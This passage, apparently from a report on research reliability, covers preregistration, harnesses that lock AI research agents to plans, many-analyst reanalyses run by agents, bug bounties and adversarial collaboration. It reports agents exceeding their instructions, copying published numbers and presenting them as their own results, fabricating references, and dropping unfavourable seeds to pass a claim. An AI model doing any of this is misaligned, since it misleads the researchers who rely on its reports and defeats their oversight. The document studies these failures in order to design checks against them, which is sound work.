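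Devezer and colleagues make a more technical objection. Reformers often say that researchers must not use the same data both to choose a hypothesis and to test it, and Devezer and colleagues deny that this holds for every analysis. The earlier example of the maths problem shows how they can be right. Testing only the men or only the women, whichever showed the larger difference, gave a 9.75% risk of a false positive. If the researcher lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0253, the risk becomes:

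1 − (1 − 0.0253)² ≈ 0.05

The researcher has used the data twice, and the error rate is still 5%. But this correction is possible only because we know there were exactly two options. A researcher who has already seen the data may not know how many other groups they would have been willing to try, and a plan is a good way to record this. So the example is a reason not to ban every second use of data, but researchers should still write the options down first.

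*The torture of straw men*, a reply on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, argues that Devezer and colleagues attack claims that are similar but not identical to those reformers make. Part of the dispute may therefore be about wording. *Preregistration, Severity, and Deviations* (2024), the preprint of Rubin's article, adds that the distinction between "confirmatory" and "exploratory" research, which many reformers rely on, seems to have no formal definition in statistics or the philosophy of science. Researchers can do without the distinction by saying which analyses they chose before seeing the data and which they chose afterwards.

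### When the data already exist

Preregistration is most convincing before anyone has collected the data, because nobody can have looked at them yet. With existing data, a time stamp shows when the researcher posted the plan, but not what they had already seen. Reinhart and Rogoff's study of public debt used existing data, so a registered plan would have proved little.

Brodeur and colleagues posted their own plan after collecting the test results but before recording which trials were preregistered. They say they had not yet run any analyses, but because they can't prove it, they ask readers to treat the whole study as exploratory.

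A researcher who has never opened a dataset may still know roughly which analyses give a positive result, from reading other papers that use it. This problem affects a large part of science, including most work in economic history, climate economics and genetics. Observational studies with plans are also so uncommon that Brodeur and colleagues didn't search for them.

Researchers can avoid fitting a plan to data they have already seen if they register the plan before new data, such as next year's unemployment figures, are released. If the data already exist, whoever holds them can refuse access until the researcher has filed a plan, and record the date. This works only if the researcher can't get a copy elsewhere. It would also suit AI agents, since someone else usually controls which files an agent can open.

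## How can an AI agent be held to a plan made in advance?

A plan restrains human researchers partly because a study takes them months. An agent can run an analysis in minutes, then write and register a plan that fits the result before anyone sees the paper. It can also run a thousand pilot experiments and register whichever worked best.

A plan binds an agent only if the agent had no access to the final test data when it made the plan. Suppose an agent pilots 100 versions of a method, none of them better than the baseline, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best version will score about 2.5 points above the average. If the agent registers that version and tests it again on the same data, it will get the same 2.5 points. On new data, the expected gain is zero however many versions the agent tried, so the pilots do no harm in themselves.

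### Waiting for the next language model

Keeping data out of reach is hard when a language model is the measuring instrument. Researchers now use models to label thousands of texts, then run statistical tests on the labels. A small change in the prompt can change the labels, and anyone can query a released model at any time.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes using a model that nobody can query yet. Researchers develop their procedure on current models, then register the prompts, settings and tests, along with a rule for which future models qualify. They run the procedure on the first qualifying model released after that. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, or researchers could reject a model because they dislike its answer.

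Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020. Public chatbots didn't exist then, so the correct share is presumably 0%. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. The imagined researcher wants to show that an intervention made people eat less on the second day, but there was no intervention, and the second day had fewer calories in about half of the pairs.

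They used 11 configurations, including leading prompts, prompts with worked examples, and settings that made the output more random. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. The 20 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Fourteen came out before Thomas and colleagues registered their own study on 25 March 2026, and six afterwards.

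| Test | Successful hacks | Hacks that failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) |
| From the last model before registration to the first one after it | 7 | 6 (85.7%) |

The seven hacks in the last row are also part of the first two counts.

A "hack" here is weaker than ordinary p-hacking because it only has to reach 53%, while a result from 100 pairs of diaries is significant only at 59% or above. Thomas and colleagues chose the lower threshold so that they could detect small shifts, but 100 coin tosses give at least 53 heads about 31% of the time. Only two of the 44 diary hacks reached 59%, and neither configuration did so on the next model. Many of the others were probably due to luck, which doesn't carry over to a new model.

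Comparing the hacks with configurations in general is more informative. About 24% of all valid diary results crossed the bar. Configurations that had crossed it on one model crossed it again on the next 27% of the time, so choosing one gave the researcher almost no advantage, which is what the protocol is meant to achieve. For the peer reviews, the figures were about 12% and 26%, so some of those hacks carried over to the next model.

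Waiting for a new model without committing to a plan wouldn't be enough. Four of the six later models could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 configurations, and a researcher free to search would find it. Even if a researcher registered the most promising hack, Thomas and colleagues found that at least 60% of such hacks failed on the next model. Genuine effects that they added to the diary data survived the change of model about as often as a repeat with the same model. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

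The protocol covers only studies that use a language model to take measurements. Waiting for a new model does not help an agent that estimates the effect of public debt on growth. Developers and their testers can also use a model before its release, so researchers with early access would need to wait for a different one.

### A budget, a log and a later holdout

For other kinds of data, researchers can withhold the final test from the agent. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) had Claude Code search for better ways to combine 23 forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. A simple average of such forecasts is known to be hard to beat.

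Shin's system has four files: written instructions, a script the agent may edit, a scoring program it may not, and a log. The agent changes the script, runs the scoring program, and logs the result before deciding whether to keep the change, so failures stay on record. It keeps the change if the score improves. Each search had a limit of about 200 experiments, though a session already under way could exceed it.

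The agent ran its searches on data up to 2016. After the searches ended, Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 and scored the final script from each search once.

| Search | Experiments | Error on the search data, compared with the simple average | Error on the holdout, compared with the simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 14.2% lower | 5.5% lower |
| 2 | 228 | 49.0% lower | 18.9% lower |
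| 3 | 201 | 19.2% lower | 8.9% higher |

Two of the three discoveries still produced gains, but much smaller ones. Neither gain was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only 36 quarters of data. The growth figures for those years were also public by the time of the search. Shin acknowledges that a model may remember them from training and that an agent with internet access could download them. Growth figures that no statistical office has published yet would make a cleaner holdout, but collecting 36 quarters of them would take nine years.

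The log also showed that the agent drifted from its instructions. Shin had told it to tune one particular method without combining it with others. When progress slowed, all three searches went beyond these limits, and the most successful one switched to ranking forecasters by their recent accuracy and correcting for their latest error. The drift was partly due to the instructions themselves, which also encouraged "more radical approaches" if the agent ran out of ideas.

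Shin separates restrictions that a program can check, such as which file the agent edited, from restrictions that depend on meaning. For example, a script that combines forbidden methods still runs and gets a score, so the scoring program can't detect the violation and someone has to read the log to find it.

### Registries, templates and gates

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent's software automatically register every hypothesis in a public, machine-readable repository before the agent runs a simulation or a laboratory test. The paper reports no trial of the idea.

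Such a registry would be most useful for showing readers how many hypotheses an agent had tested, including those that never led to a paper. Bisht and colleagues argue that registration would be so easy that avoiding it would be "a deliberate act against scientific integrity". That seems too optimistic, because an agent could run a quick test while debugging and register the hypothesis afterwards. To prevent this, the harness would have to withhold the data until the registry confirms the entry.

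*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for studies whose subjects are AI agents, for example in economic games. Researchers fill in the exact model version, the full prompts, the statistical tests and what they will do when a model refuses to answer. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilots.

To show why this matters, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number seen earlier. The results ranged from a reverse effect to a stronger anchoring effect than people usually show. Some of that variation reflects real differences between the nine models and five questions tested. But a researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and present their agreement as a robust finding. Vaccaro hasn't tested whether the template prevents such selective reporting.

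The economist John Horton and his colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, object that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that a plan matters more when experiments are cheap, because researchers are more likely to try many and not report them all. Vaccaro is right about the danger, but a researcher can still lie about how many pilot experiments they ran. This problem is easier to solve with a research agent, because the harness running the agent can count the pilots itself.

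ResearchLoop (Xia and Wang, 2026) is a system that controls what an agent may claim once it has results. A ledger lists each claim along with the evidence it needs. A program called a gate checks that evidence, and the agent's paper can't report a claim as a result unless the claim passes.

In the main test of ResearchLoop, the model Qwen3.6-27B wrote reports on 16 invented research tasks, three times each. The share of unsupported claims was about 13% with an ordinary prompt and about 5% with ResearchLoop, a difference of 8.43 percentage points. The difference was not quite statistically significant when the researchers compared the tasks (p = 0.081). In an earlier round of 225 runs, they had found that the gate made no difference. They later corrected their scoring script, which had counted introductory sentences as unsupported claims. The error had mostly affected runs without the gate,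 so correcting it should have made the gate look less useful.

The score itself is a bigger concern, because the script counted a claim as supported if it referred to a file, table, metric or calculation in the agent's workspace, without checking whether the evidence supported the claim. An agent could therefore improve its score just by citing more files.

Gates can have the same weakness. Xia and Wang's example gate for the claim that ResearchLoop reduces unsupported claims only checks that three kinds of file exist, so it would pass even if the files showed no reduction. A gate like this wouldn't have stopped the agent in Fujimura's run 018, which had all the right files and still wrote a wrong abstract. To catch that error, the gate would have needed to compare the control runs with the main result.

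### A plan that a program can check

A single plan can combine these ideas. Suppose an agent is testing whether a new learning-rate schedule makes an image classifier more accurate. The schedule sets how much the network changes at each training step.

| Part of the plan | What the agent commits to | What the harness checks |
|---|---|---|
| Primary metric | Accuracy on 10,000 sealed test images after the last round of training | It computes the accuracy itself from the agent's predictions |
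| Baseline | The same network with the standard schedule, tuned with the same number of pilot runs | The two settings files differ only in the schedule, and the log shows equal numbers of pilots |
| Seeds | 1 to 10 for each schedule | All 20 results are present |
| Exclusion rule | Repeat a run with the same seed only if the hardware fails; a run that trains badly stays in | Every repeated run has a hardware error in its log |
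| Stopping rule | 90 rounds of training per run, 20 runs and one scoring session | It counts the rounds and runs, then closes access to the test |
| Decision rule | Claim a gain only if the 95% confidence interval for the average difference is above zero | It calculates the interval and marks the claim as passed or failed |

When the plan and code are final, the harness computes a hash of each file. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and any change to the file almost certainly produces a different one. The harness sends the hashes to a public registry, which returns a time stamp. The harness runs the code on the test images only after it receives the time stamp. The hash shows that nobody changed the plan, the time stamp shows when the plan existed, and the lock on the test images keeps the agent from using those images to write the plan.

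At the end, the harness computes the hashes again and compares the final code, settings and results with the plan. Suppose the new schedule beats the baseline by these amounts, in percentage points, for seeds 1 to 10:

1.1, 0.4, 0.9, −0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 1.0, 0.3, −0.9, 0.8

The average gain is 0.40 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.91, so the agent can't claim an improvement. If it leaves out seeds 4 and 9 because those runs "looked unstable", the average rises to 0.71, with an interval from 0.47 to 0.95. A reader who saw only the eight remaining seeds would find this convincing. The harness would detect that four of the 20 results were missing, find no hardware errors to justify leaving them out, and block the claim.

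The harness can't check whether the plan is good. The file for the new schedule might also contain an unrelated improvement, which would be a violation of meaning like the ones in Shin's log. The harness can show a reviewer every line that differs between the two versions, but the reviewer has to judge whether those lines do only what the plan describes. The agent also must not be able to edit the harness or the log, or it could change the checks along with the code.

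### Where exploration stays free

Before it registers the plan, the agent can run as many pilots as its budget allows on the training and validation data. It can plot every variable, drop an idea or change the question, as long as the harness logs what the agent tried. Some decisions can stay open even after registration. Vaccaro's template allows plans with stages, which can include a rule such as using harder questions if a pilot model answers more than 90% correctly. ResearchLoop has less strict gates for exploratory work that isn't yet meant for a paper.

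After the final test, the agent can run any other analyses, as long as it labels them exploratory. If it finds something surprising, it can write a new plan and test the finding on data it hasn't seen.

Agents like those that Kirgis and colleagues studied already change course too rarely, and registering a plan in the first hour could make this worse. An agent should therefore register its plan only after its pilots suggest that the design can answer the question, but before the harness unlocks the test data.

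## What do independent reanalysis and red teams find?

A harness can check that an agent followed its plan, but to find out whether the plan was sensible, somebody else usually has to redo part of the work. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, distinguish three ways of doing this with the original data:

| Kind of reanalysis | What it can expose | What it misses |
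|---|---|---|
| Rerun the original code | Missing files, miscopied numbers, results that change from one computer to another | Any mistake in the code itself |
| Write new code from the paper's description | Bugs, and steps that the paper leaves out or describes wrongly | Poor choices that the paper describes accurately |
| Analyse the data afresh | Conclusions that depend on one of several defensible choices | Choices that every analyst makes in the same way |

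Suppose a paper reports that a training course raised wages by 4%, and says that the researchers left out everyone over 65. A typo makes the code leave out everyone over 56 instead. Rerunning the code gives 4% again. An analyst who writes new code from the paper uses the correct cutoff and gets 1%. Another analyst, who has only the data and the question, decides to keep the workers over 65 and gets 2%. That choice isn't a mistake, but it shows that the result depends on which workers are included.

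These methods will reveal a fault in the data only if someone looks at the data closely. A replication can avoid that problem because it uses new data.

### Many teams, one dataset

People who analyse the same data independently often disagree. In a 2018 study, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams to test, using the same data, whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that 20 teams found significant evidence that they do and nine did not. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) gives the range of estimated odds ratios as 0.89 to 2.93, or from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to almost three times the odds.

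Counting how many teams found a significant effect can make the teams look more divided than they are. If one team gets an odds ratio of 1.30 with a 95% confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.67, and another gets 1.28 with an interval from 0.99 to 1.65, the first reports a significant effect and the second doesn't, although their estimates are nearly the same. The range of the estimates is more informative, and here it was wide.

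Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) had 70 teams test nine hypotheses on the same brain scans, and the results again varied widely. Albert Menkveld and colleagues (2024) gave 164 teams the same data on European stock futures and six hypotheses to test. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, report that the middle half of those 164 teams' estimates spanned a range about as large as the standard error of a single estimate.

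To see what this means for a single paper, suppose the standard error is 1 and the teams' estimates follow a bell curve. If the middle half of them covers a range of 1, their standard deviation is about 0.74. Combining the two sources of uncertainty gives:

√(1² + 0.74²) ≈ 1.24

A paper that reports only the usual standard error would therefore need error bars about 24% wider. This assumes that the two sources are independent and that every team's choices are equally reasonable. The second assumption overrates the weaker teams' choices.

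It is hard to find out which choices make teams' results differ. Balaji and colleagues note that when 73 teams analysed the same data on immigration and social policy, the factors the organisers could identify left 95.2% of the variation in results unexplained. Perhaps the unexplained variation comes from many small, undocumented decisions.

Rerunning code gives more reassuring results. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, cite a large audit at a management journal that recovered the reported results of most articles whose data and code had been shared. The project that tried to replicate 274 social science claims succeeded with only 55%. The two projects covered different papers, so their success rates aren't directly comparable, but a successful rerun is clearly much weaker evidence for a claim than a successful replication.

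Such projects are also slow. Kohler and colleagues point out that recent ones needed hundreds of trained researchers and still covered a negligible fraction of the literature. Agents could cover far more if they can do the work.

### Agents that rerun the code

In *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues gave two agents the data and code behind 54 papers and asked for 221 specific results. The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex. For ten results, the necessary data were missing and the right answer was to say so. The researchers had run all the code three times and kept only results that came out the same each time, so the scores measure the agents' skill rather than the quality of the papers.

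They then gave the agents the published papers as well. In a final version, they also prompted the agents to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to the published ones. Each agent did every task three times.

| What the agent received | Claude Code, all tasks | Codex, all tasks | Claude Code, impossible tasks | Codex, impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
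| Data and code | 93.4% | 62.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and the paper | 94.5% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Data, code, the paper and the nudge | 94.1% | 74.1% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

On the impossible tasks, the agents that went wrong presented numbers from the paper as their own results. Access to the paper had already lowered Claude Code's score from 100% to 63.3%, so Alizadeh and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that the nudge caused its fall to 70%. The nudge does seem to have affected Codex, which went from 27 correct answers out of 30 to 18, though this drop comes from only ten different tasks.

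The nudge also raised Codex's overall score, mainly because the agent gave up less often. With neither the paper nor the nudge, it failed to produce an answer for 17.8% of the tasks, and with both it failed for 0.5%. But the nudge also made Codex more likely to invent a successful check, so the higher overall score alone doesn't show that Codex became a better checker.

### Agents that write new code

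Kohler and colleagues hid the published results from their agents because, in early versions of the system, agents that could see the results often copied them. A language model extracted the methods from each paper and blanked out every number in its tables. The agents received the methods, the empty tables and the data, and had to write the code themselves. The test covered 48 economics and political science papers whose results people had already reproduced.

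The best agent, GPT-5.4 running in the open-source tool OpenCode, got the sign right for 91% of the coefficients it produced. Guessing "positive" every time would have been right for 68%. Over 80% of its coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence interval. It left about a fifth of the coefficients blank, which these percentages exclude. On average, it took 35 minutes and cost $7.54 per paper.

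When the numbers didn't match, the most common reason was that the paper had described its method incompletely or wrongly. One paper didn't say which code in the data stood for Democrats. Claude Code guessed 100, while the OpenCode agent correctly guessed 200. A correct guess gets the right number but hides the gap in the paper's description, so an agent that checks a paper should list its guesses along with its results.

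The agents' own mistakes were the second most common cause of mismatches. Kohler and colleagues also repeated the process for 20 papers with two of the agents, and about half of the coefficients differed significantly between runs. A mismatch is therefore a reason to check the code and repeat the run several times before accusing anyone of an error.

### Agents that analyse the data afresh

Bertran and colleagues ran an agent version of a many-analyst study 4,946 times. They used the football data, an experiment on whether AI tools slow programmers down, and a long-running survey of American voters. The agents ran on four models from 2025. Each agent received a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and made all other choices itself.

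Even with the quantity fixed, the agents disagreed. In the voter survey, some found a positive effect and others a negative one. The prompt also strongly influenced the results. One version described the hypothesis as implausible, and another openly encouraged p-hacking. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between these two by 34 percentage points for the voter survey and 66 for the programming experiment. Describing the hypothesis as plausible rather than implausible made only a modest difference. Similarly, in the immigration experiment, telling an agent what it believed had much less effect than telling it to cherry-pick.

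An AI auditor read the full log of every run and passed 3,303 of them (67%). It rejected 53% to 57% of the runs with prompts that asked for supporting evidence, compared with 21% to 23% of the others. The rejections reduced the influence of the prompt but didn't remove it. An auditor that reads one run at a time can catch an agent that tries 30 models and reports the best, but not a person who runs 30 honest agents and publishes the one with the most convenient answer, because each run is acceptable by itself.

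The same approach can test a published analysis. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the documented method of one of the human teams that had analyzed the football data, and let them fill in the rest. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original estimate, so the team's undocumented choices probably didn't matter much.

Gao and Xiao modelled their experiment on Menkveld's study. They gave about 7 billion records of trades and quotes for a fund that tracks the American stock market to 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had to determine whether six features of the market had changed between 2015 and 2024. Each worked in a sealed software container, because in trial runs agents had found and read each other's reports.

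All 150 agents found that the gap between buying and selling prices, which the instructions defined exactly, had declined, and most put the decline at a little over 6% a year. The instructions didn't define trading volume. Ninety agents measured it in dollars and found it grew by about 6.1% a year, while 60 counted shares and found it fell by about 4.6% a year. Both answers are right, because the price of a share rose. This choice explains 95% of the variation in the agents' estimates, whereas the organisers of the human immigration study could explain hardly any of the variation in theirs. Someone has to decide what "volume" should mean in a case like this, because adding more analysts won't settle it.

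All 150 agents fitted a straight line through time. Only 35% of Menkveld's human teams did that, while 58% calculated changes from one period to the next, which no agent did. The agents' instructions may have encouraged the straight-line fit by asking for an average change per year. The agents' choices also differed by model. For market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose one type of measure and every Opus agent chose another.

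Gao and Xiao later gave the same task to 35 Codex agents, and 34 of them measured trading volume by counting shares. If Gao and Xiao had used only Codex, they would have seen near-perfect agreement that volume fell, and might not have noticed that there was a choice of how to measure it.

### Why agreement after seeing the best papers is imitation

After the independent analyses, each agent received written reviews from two other AI agents and revised its work. It then saw the five reports that the reviewers had rated highest, and revised again. This table shows the range covered by the middle half of the estimates, in percentage points a year:

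| Question | Independent analysis | After AI review | After seeing the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realized spread | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

The reviews barely changed the spread, although 42% of the agents switched to a different measure after reading them. That isn't necessarily a failure, because if dollars and shares are both reasonable measures, a good reviewer has no reason to push everyone towards one of them. The experiment doesn't show whether the reviews made any individual analysis more correct.

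The top five reports had a much stronger effect. To measure trading volume, two of them used dollars, two used shares and one used the number of trades. Afterwards, 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Only 14 of the 150 kept their original measure. The two groups largely swapped measures, whereas most of the switching should have gone in one direction if the reports had contained a good argument for one measure.

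For price impact, four of the five reports used the same measure, and 58 of the 60 agents that had used the main alternative switched to it. The two measures capture different things, and the agents' first choice wasn't wrong, even though the switch looks more sensible.

Agreement confirms a result only if the analysts could have disagreed. If 150 agents work separately, any of their answers could expose a mistake by differing from the rest. That check is lost when they all copy the same five reports, because they also copy any mistakes and agree just as closely as if the reports were right. A useful follow-up would be to plant a known error in the top five reports and count how many agents copy it.

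People may do this as well. Peer feedback reduced the spread among Menkveld's teams by 47% over four stages, and those teams also saw the best papers. The studies asked mostly different questions about different markets, so we can't safely conclude that people handle feedback better. In either case, researchers should keep the independent estimates as evidence and report them alongside any revised estimates.

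All three stages cost $1,558. Gao and Xiao compare this with the 27 person-years that went into the human study, which would cost about $2.7 million at a salary of $100,000 a year.

### Listing the choices instead of sampling them

Most of the 150 agents rediscovered the same few choices, so running many agents is a wasteful way to map the options. In their later paper, Gao and Xiao have one agent list all the defensible choices in a published study. A second agent removes invalid options and fixes the significance test before anyone calculates an estimate. A third writes code that runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth reviews the code.

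Agents reanalyzed ten papers from a leading management journal. They recovered the original estimates in all ten, then calculated 1,755 alternatives. In nine papers, most alternatives showed an effect in the same direction as the published result, but statistical significance was much less robust. In eight papers, fewer than half of the alternatives gave a significant effect in the published direction, and in two of these none did. In each of the other two papers, most alternatives gave such an effect for one result, but few did for another.

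These numbers don't mean that eight of the ten papers are wrong. Gao and Xiao didn't draw the ten as a single random sample, and the second agent often chose a stricter significance test than the original researchers had. In three papers, it rejected the researchers' main choice as invalid, and an expert might side with the researchers. The percentages also depend on how the agents divide the options, since five similar versions of a bad option count five times.

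The method is more useful for showing which choice matters. In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of the combinations that used the published definition of the outcome, but in 2% of those that used another. Readers can then debate that definition, which they may know something about. The median cost was $56 a paper.

A list can still leave out a choice that matters. According to Balaji and colleagues, about a third of the 1,120 choices in Bertran's experiment did not fit the researchers' categories. Their own system, ForkSCOPE, groups the choices it finds in the finished code. This catches decisions that an analyst made but didn't mention, but not options that no analyst tried.

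### Paying people to find mistakes

A red team looks for faults without necessarily redoing the analysis. FORRT's *Red Teams* traces the term to the military, where one group attacks a plan and another defends it. In May 2020, the psychologist Nicholas Coles, Daniël Lakens and their colleagues began a small trial called the Red Team Challenge. Five people each received $200 to examine the data, code and manuscript of one of Coles's projects, and a further reward for every critical error they found, according to *Get your research project reviewed by the red team* (2020).

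If reviewers earn money for each critical error they find, someone else should decide which errors are critical. Coles asked Ruben Arslan to be the neutral arbiter because Arslan had been sceptical of his plans at a conference. This was sensible, since a friendly arbiter could dismiss serious objections. Lakens and Tiokhin (2020), in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)*, call the trial a feasibility study. With one project and no comparison group, it could show that people will do this work for money, but not how much the work improves research in general.

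Arslan and Malte Elson, a psychologist in Bern, later started ERROR, a larger programme for published papers. It began in February 2024 with a budget of 250,000 Swiss francs. It pays authors 250 francs to submit a paper and pays 250 to 2,000 francs to anyone who finds a mistake, according to Horizons (2024). Science Surf's *A bug bounty program in science* gives different figures, with up to 1,000 francs for checking a paper and bonuses up to a maximum of 2,500. At 250 francs for the author and 1,000 for the reviewer, the budget would cover 200 papers before bonuses and staff costs.

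ERROR judges severity partly by consequences, so it pays the largest bonuses for errors that lead to a major correction or a retraction. University of Bern's *ERROR* explains that authors earn more if their work proves reliable, which gives them a reason to take part. The organisers expect most published research to contain some errors and pay both authors and reviewers bonuses even when the errors are minor, according to a description that ERROR reposted in July 2025.

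The programme also aims to estimate how common errors are, so it chooses papers for their importance rather than because someone suspects a mistake. But The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* notes that authors have to agree to a review. Those who doubt their own work may well refuse, which would make the error rate among reviewed papers lower than the rate among influential papers in general.

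Grading faults by severity would also help agents like the one Kirgis and colleagues studied, which gave no special weight to its reviewer's decisive objection. A harness could require a reviewing agent to state which conclusion each fault would change, and have a separate agent or a person settle disputes about those judgments.

### Auditing a paper against its own files

Google has automated some of these checks for papers that AI systems write. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) describes a principle called Chain-of-Evidence. Every claim in a paper must have a recorded link to its evidence, such as a line in a log or the code that ran, and the evidence must support the claim. The script that scored ResearchLoop did not check for support and accepted any claim that pointed to a file.

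In their audit, they rerun the code and compare the score with the one in the paper. They also inspect the code for cheating, such as reading the answer file, and look up every reference in academic databases. They use language models to compare the paper's description of its method with the code.

Meng and Pfister applied the audit to 75 papers on five computing problems, written by Science One, which they built, and four other systems. In papers from the worst of the other systems, 21% of references were to papers that don't exist. Some papers described sophisticated algorithms, such as "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers", but the code contained a simple fixed rule. Science One's papers had no invented references, and all their scores came out the same in the rerun.

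Google designed both the audit and the winning system, so the comparison is not independent. Science One takes all its references from a database, which makes it almost certain to pass a test for invented references. A real reference can still fail to support the sentence that cites it, and the reference check doesn't test for that.

The audit is still worth running, because invented references and misdescribed methods are common enough to matter and a program can find many of them without an expert. But it only compares a paper with the paper's own code, logs and sources. If an agent counts shares when dollars would have been the better measure, and accurately reports that it counted shares, its paper will pass all four checks. To expose that choice, someone has to reanalyse the data without seeing the first answer.

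## When do rival theorists settle a dispute by a test agreed in advance?

Reanalysis can show that two researchers disagree without showing which is right. If they hold rival theories, they may go on disagreeing for decades. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained in *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, that bias enters when researchers design experiments, because they use their intuition to pick the ones most likely to support their theories. His remedy was to have the rivals design the experiment together. Each side in an adversarial collaboration has a theory of its own that can fail, whereas a red team only has to find faults.

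### Kahneman's procedure

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, set out the steps for such a test. The rivals agree on a study and try to name results that would change their minds at least a little. They also say in advance how they would interpret results that go against them. An arbiter whom both sides trust records these predictions, and collects and controls the data. Today the rivals can also preregister the predictions. The rivals and the arbiter then publish a joint paper, with separate discussions if the rivals still disagree. If one side stops cooperating, the arbiter can publish with the other.

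The rivals also agree in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, so each side may propose one more study. Mellers and colleagues called the method new, but an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had already done something similar.

The dispute in the 2001 paper was about Linda, an imaginary former student activist. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People made the same kind of error when asked how many women like Linda fit each description. Ralph Hertwig suspected that some of them read "bank tellers and active feminists" as bank tellers plus feminists. He proposed a clearer wording, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", and predicted that it would eliminate the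 error, while Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't.

Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, asked separate groups how many of 100 people like Linda fit one description or the other:

| Experiment | Average estimate, bank tellers | Average estimate, bank tellers "and are" feminists |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People also judge one unrelated description | 24.6 | 40.2 |
| 2. No other descriptions (Hertwig's proposal) | 21.4 | 21.8 |
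| 3. People also judge five other descriptions (Kahneman's proposal) | 14.3 | 22.8 |

The error appeared in the first and third experiments but not the second. None of the three researchers had expected this. Hertwig conceded that ambiguous wording was only one cause, and Kahneman conceded that people avoid the error under some conditions, but they still explained the results differently. A 2021 replication, which FORRT records as mixed, found the error for Linda and no support for the ambiguity explanation. It found no error for James, a second character from the original study.

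### Income and happiness

In 2010 Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that happiness rises with income but levels off somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth's *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021) contradicted this. Killingsworth had collected over a million reports from Americans about how they felt at that moment, and found that happiness rose in proportion to the logarithm of income, just as steeply above $80,000 as below it. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 therefore adds as much happiness as going from $50,000 to $100,000.

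Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked together, with Mellers as the third party. Their new hypothesis was that the levelling off applies only to an unhappy minority. They tested this on Killingsworth's data in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023). They sorted the people in each income group by happiness instead of averaging them. They then compared those at the 15th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 85th percentiles across income groups, according to a chart caption in South Seattle Emerald's *Weekend Reads* (2023).

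Killingsworth and colleagues found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy 20%. Knowledge at Wharton explains that this group's happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then stopped rising. Happiness kept rising steadily for people in the middle, and for the happiest it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

An average can keep rising steadily after one group has stopped gaining, as an invented example shows. Suppose that doubling an income of $50,000 raises happiness by 3 points for the least happy third of people, 2 for the middle third and 1 for the happiest third. Doubling it again adds 0, 2 and 4 points. The average gain is 2 points both times, even though the least happy third gained nothing from the second doubling.

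The 2010 study had a different problem. Its questions could not distinguish degrees of happiness among happy people, who already scored at the top of the scale, so it could detect improvement mainly among unhappy people. Each side had found part of the pattern, which made it easier for them to agree.

This was a weaker test than Kahneman's procedure calls for. The data already existed, and Killingsworth, one of the rivals, analysed them himself. Deaton took no part, and according to a note in the paper, readers should not assume that he endorses it.

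The joint conclusion may also be wrong. Ruben Arslan, the neutral arbiter in the Red Team Challenge, points out that the researchers took the $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study instead of estimating it from Killingsworth's data. In *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, Arslan (2024) adds that they fitted separate lines below and above the threshold without making the lines meet, so estimated happiness among the unhappiest 15% jumps at $100,000, which doesn't fit the explanation. Rivals have little reason to attack an account that makes both of them partly right, so it still needs outside critics.

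### Two theories of consciousness

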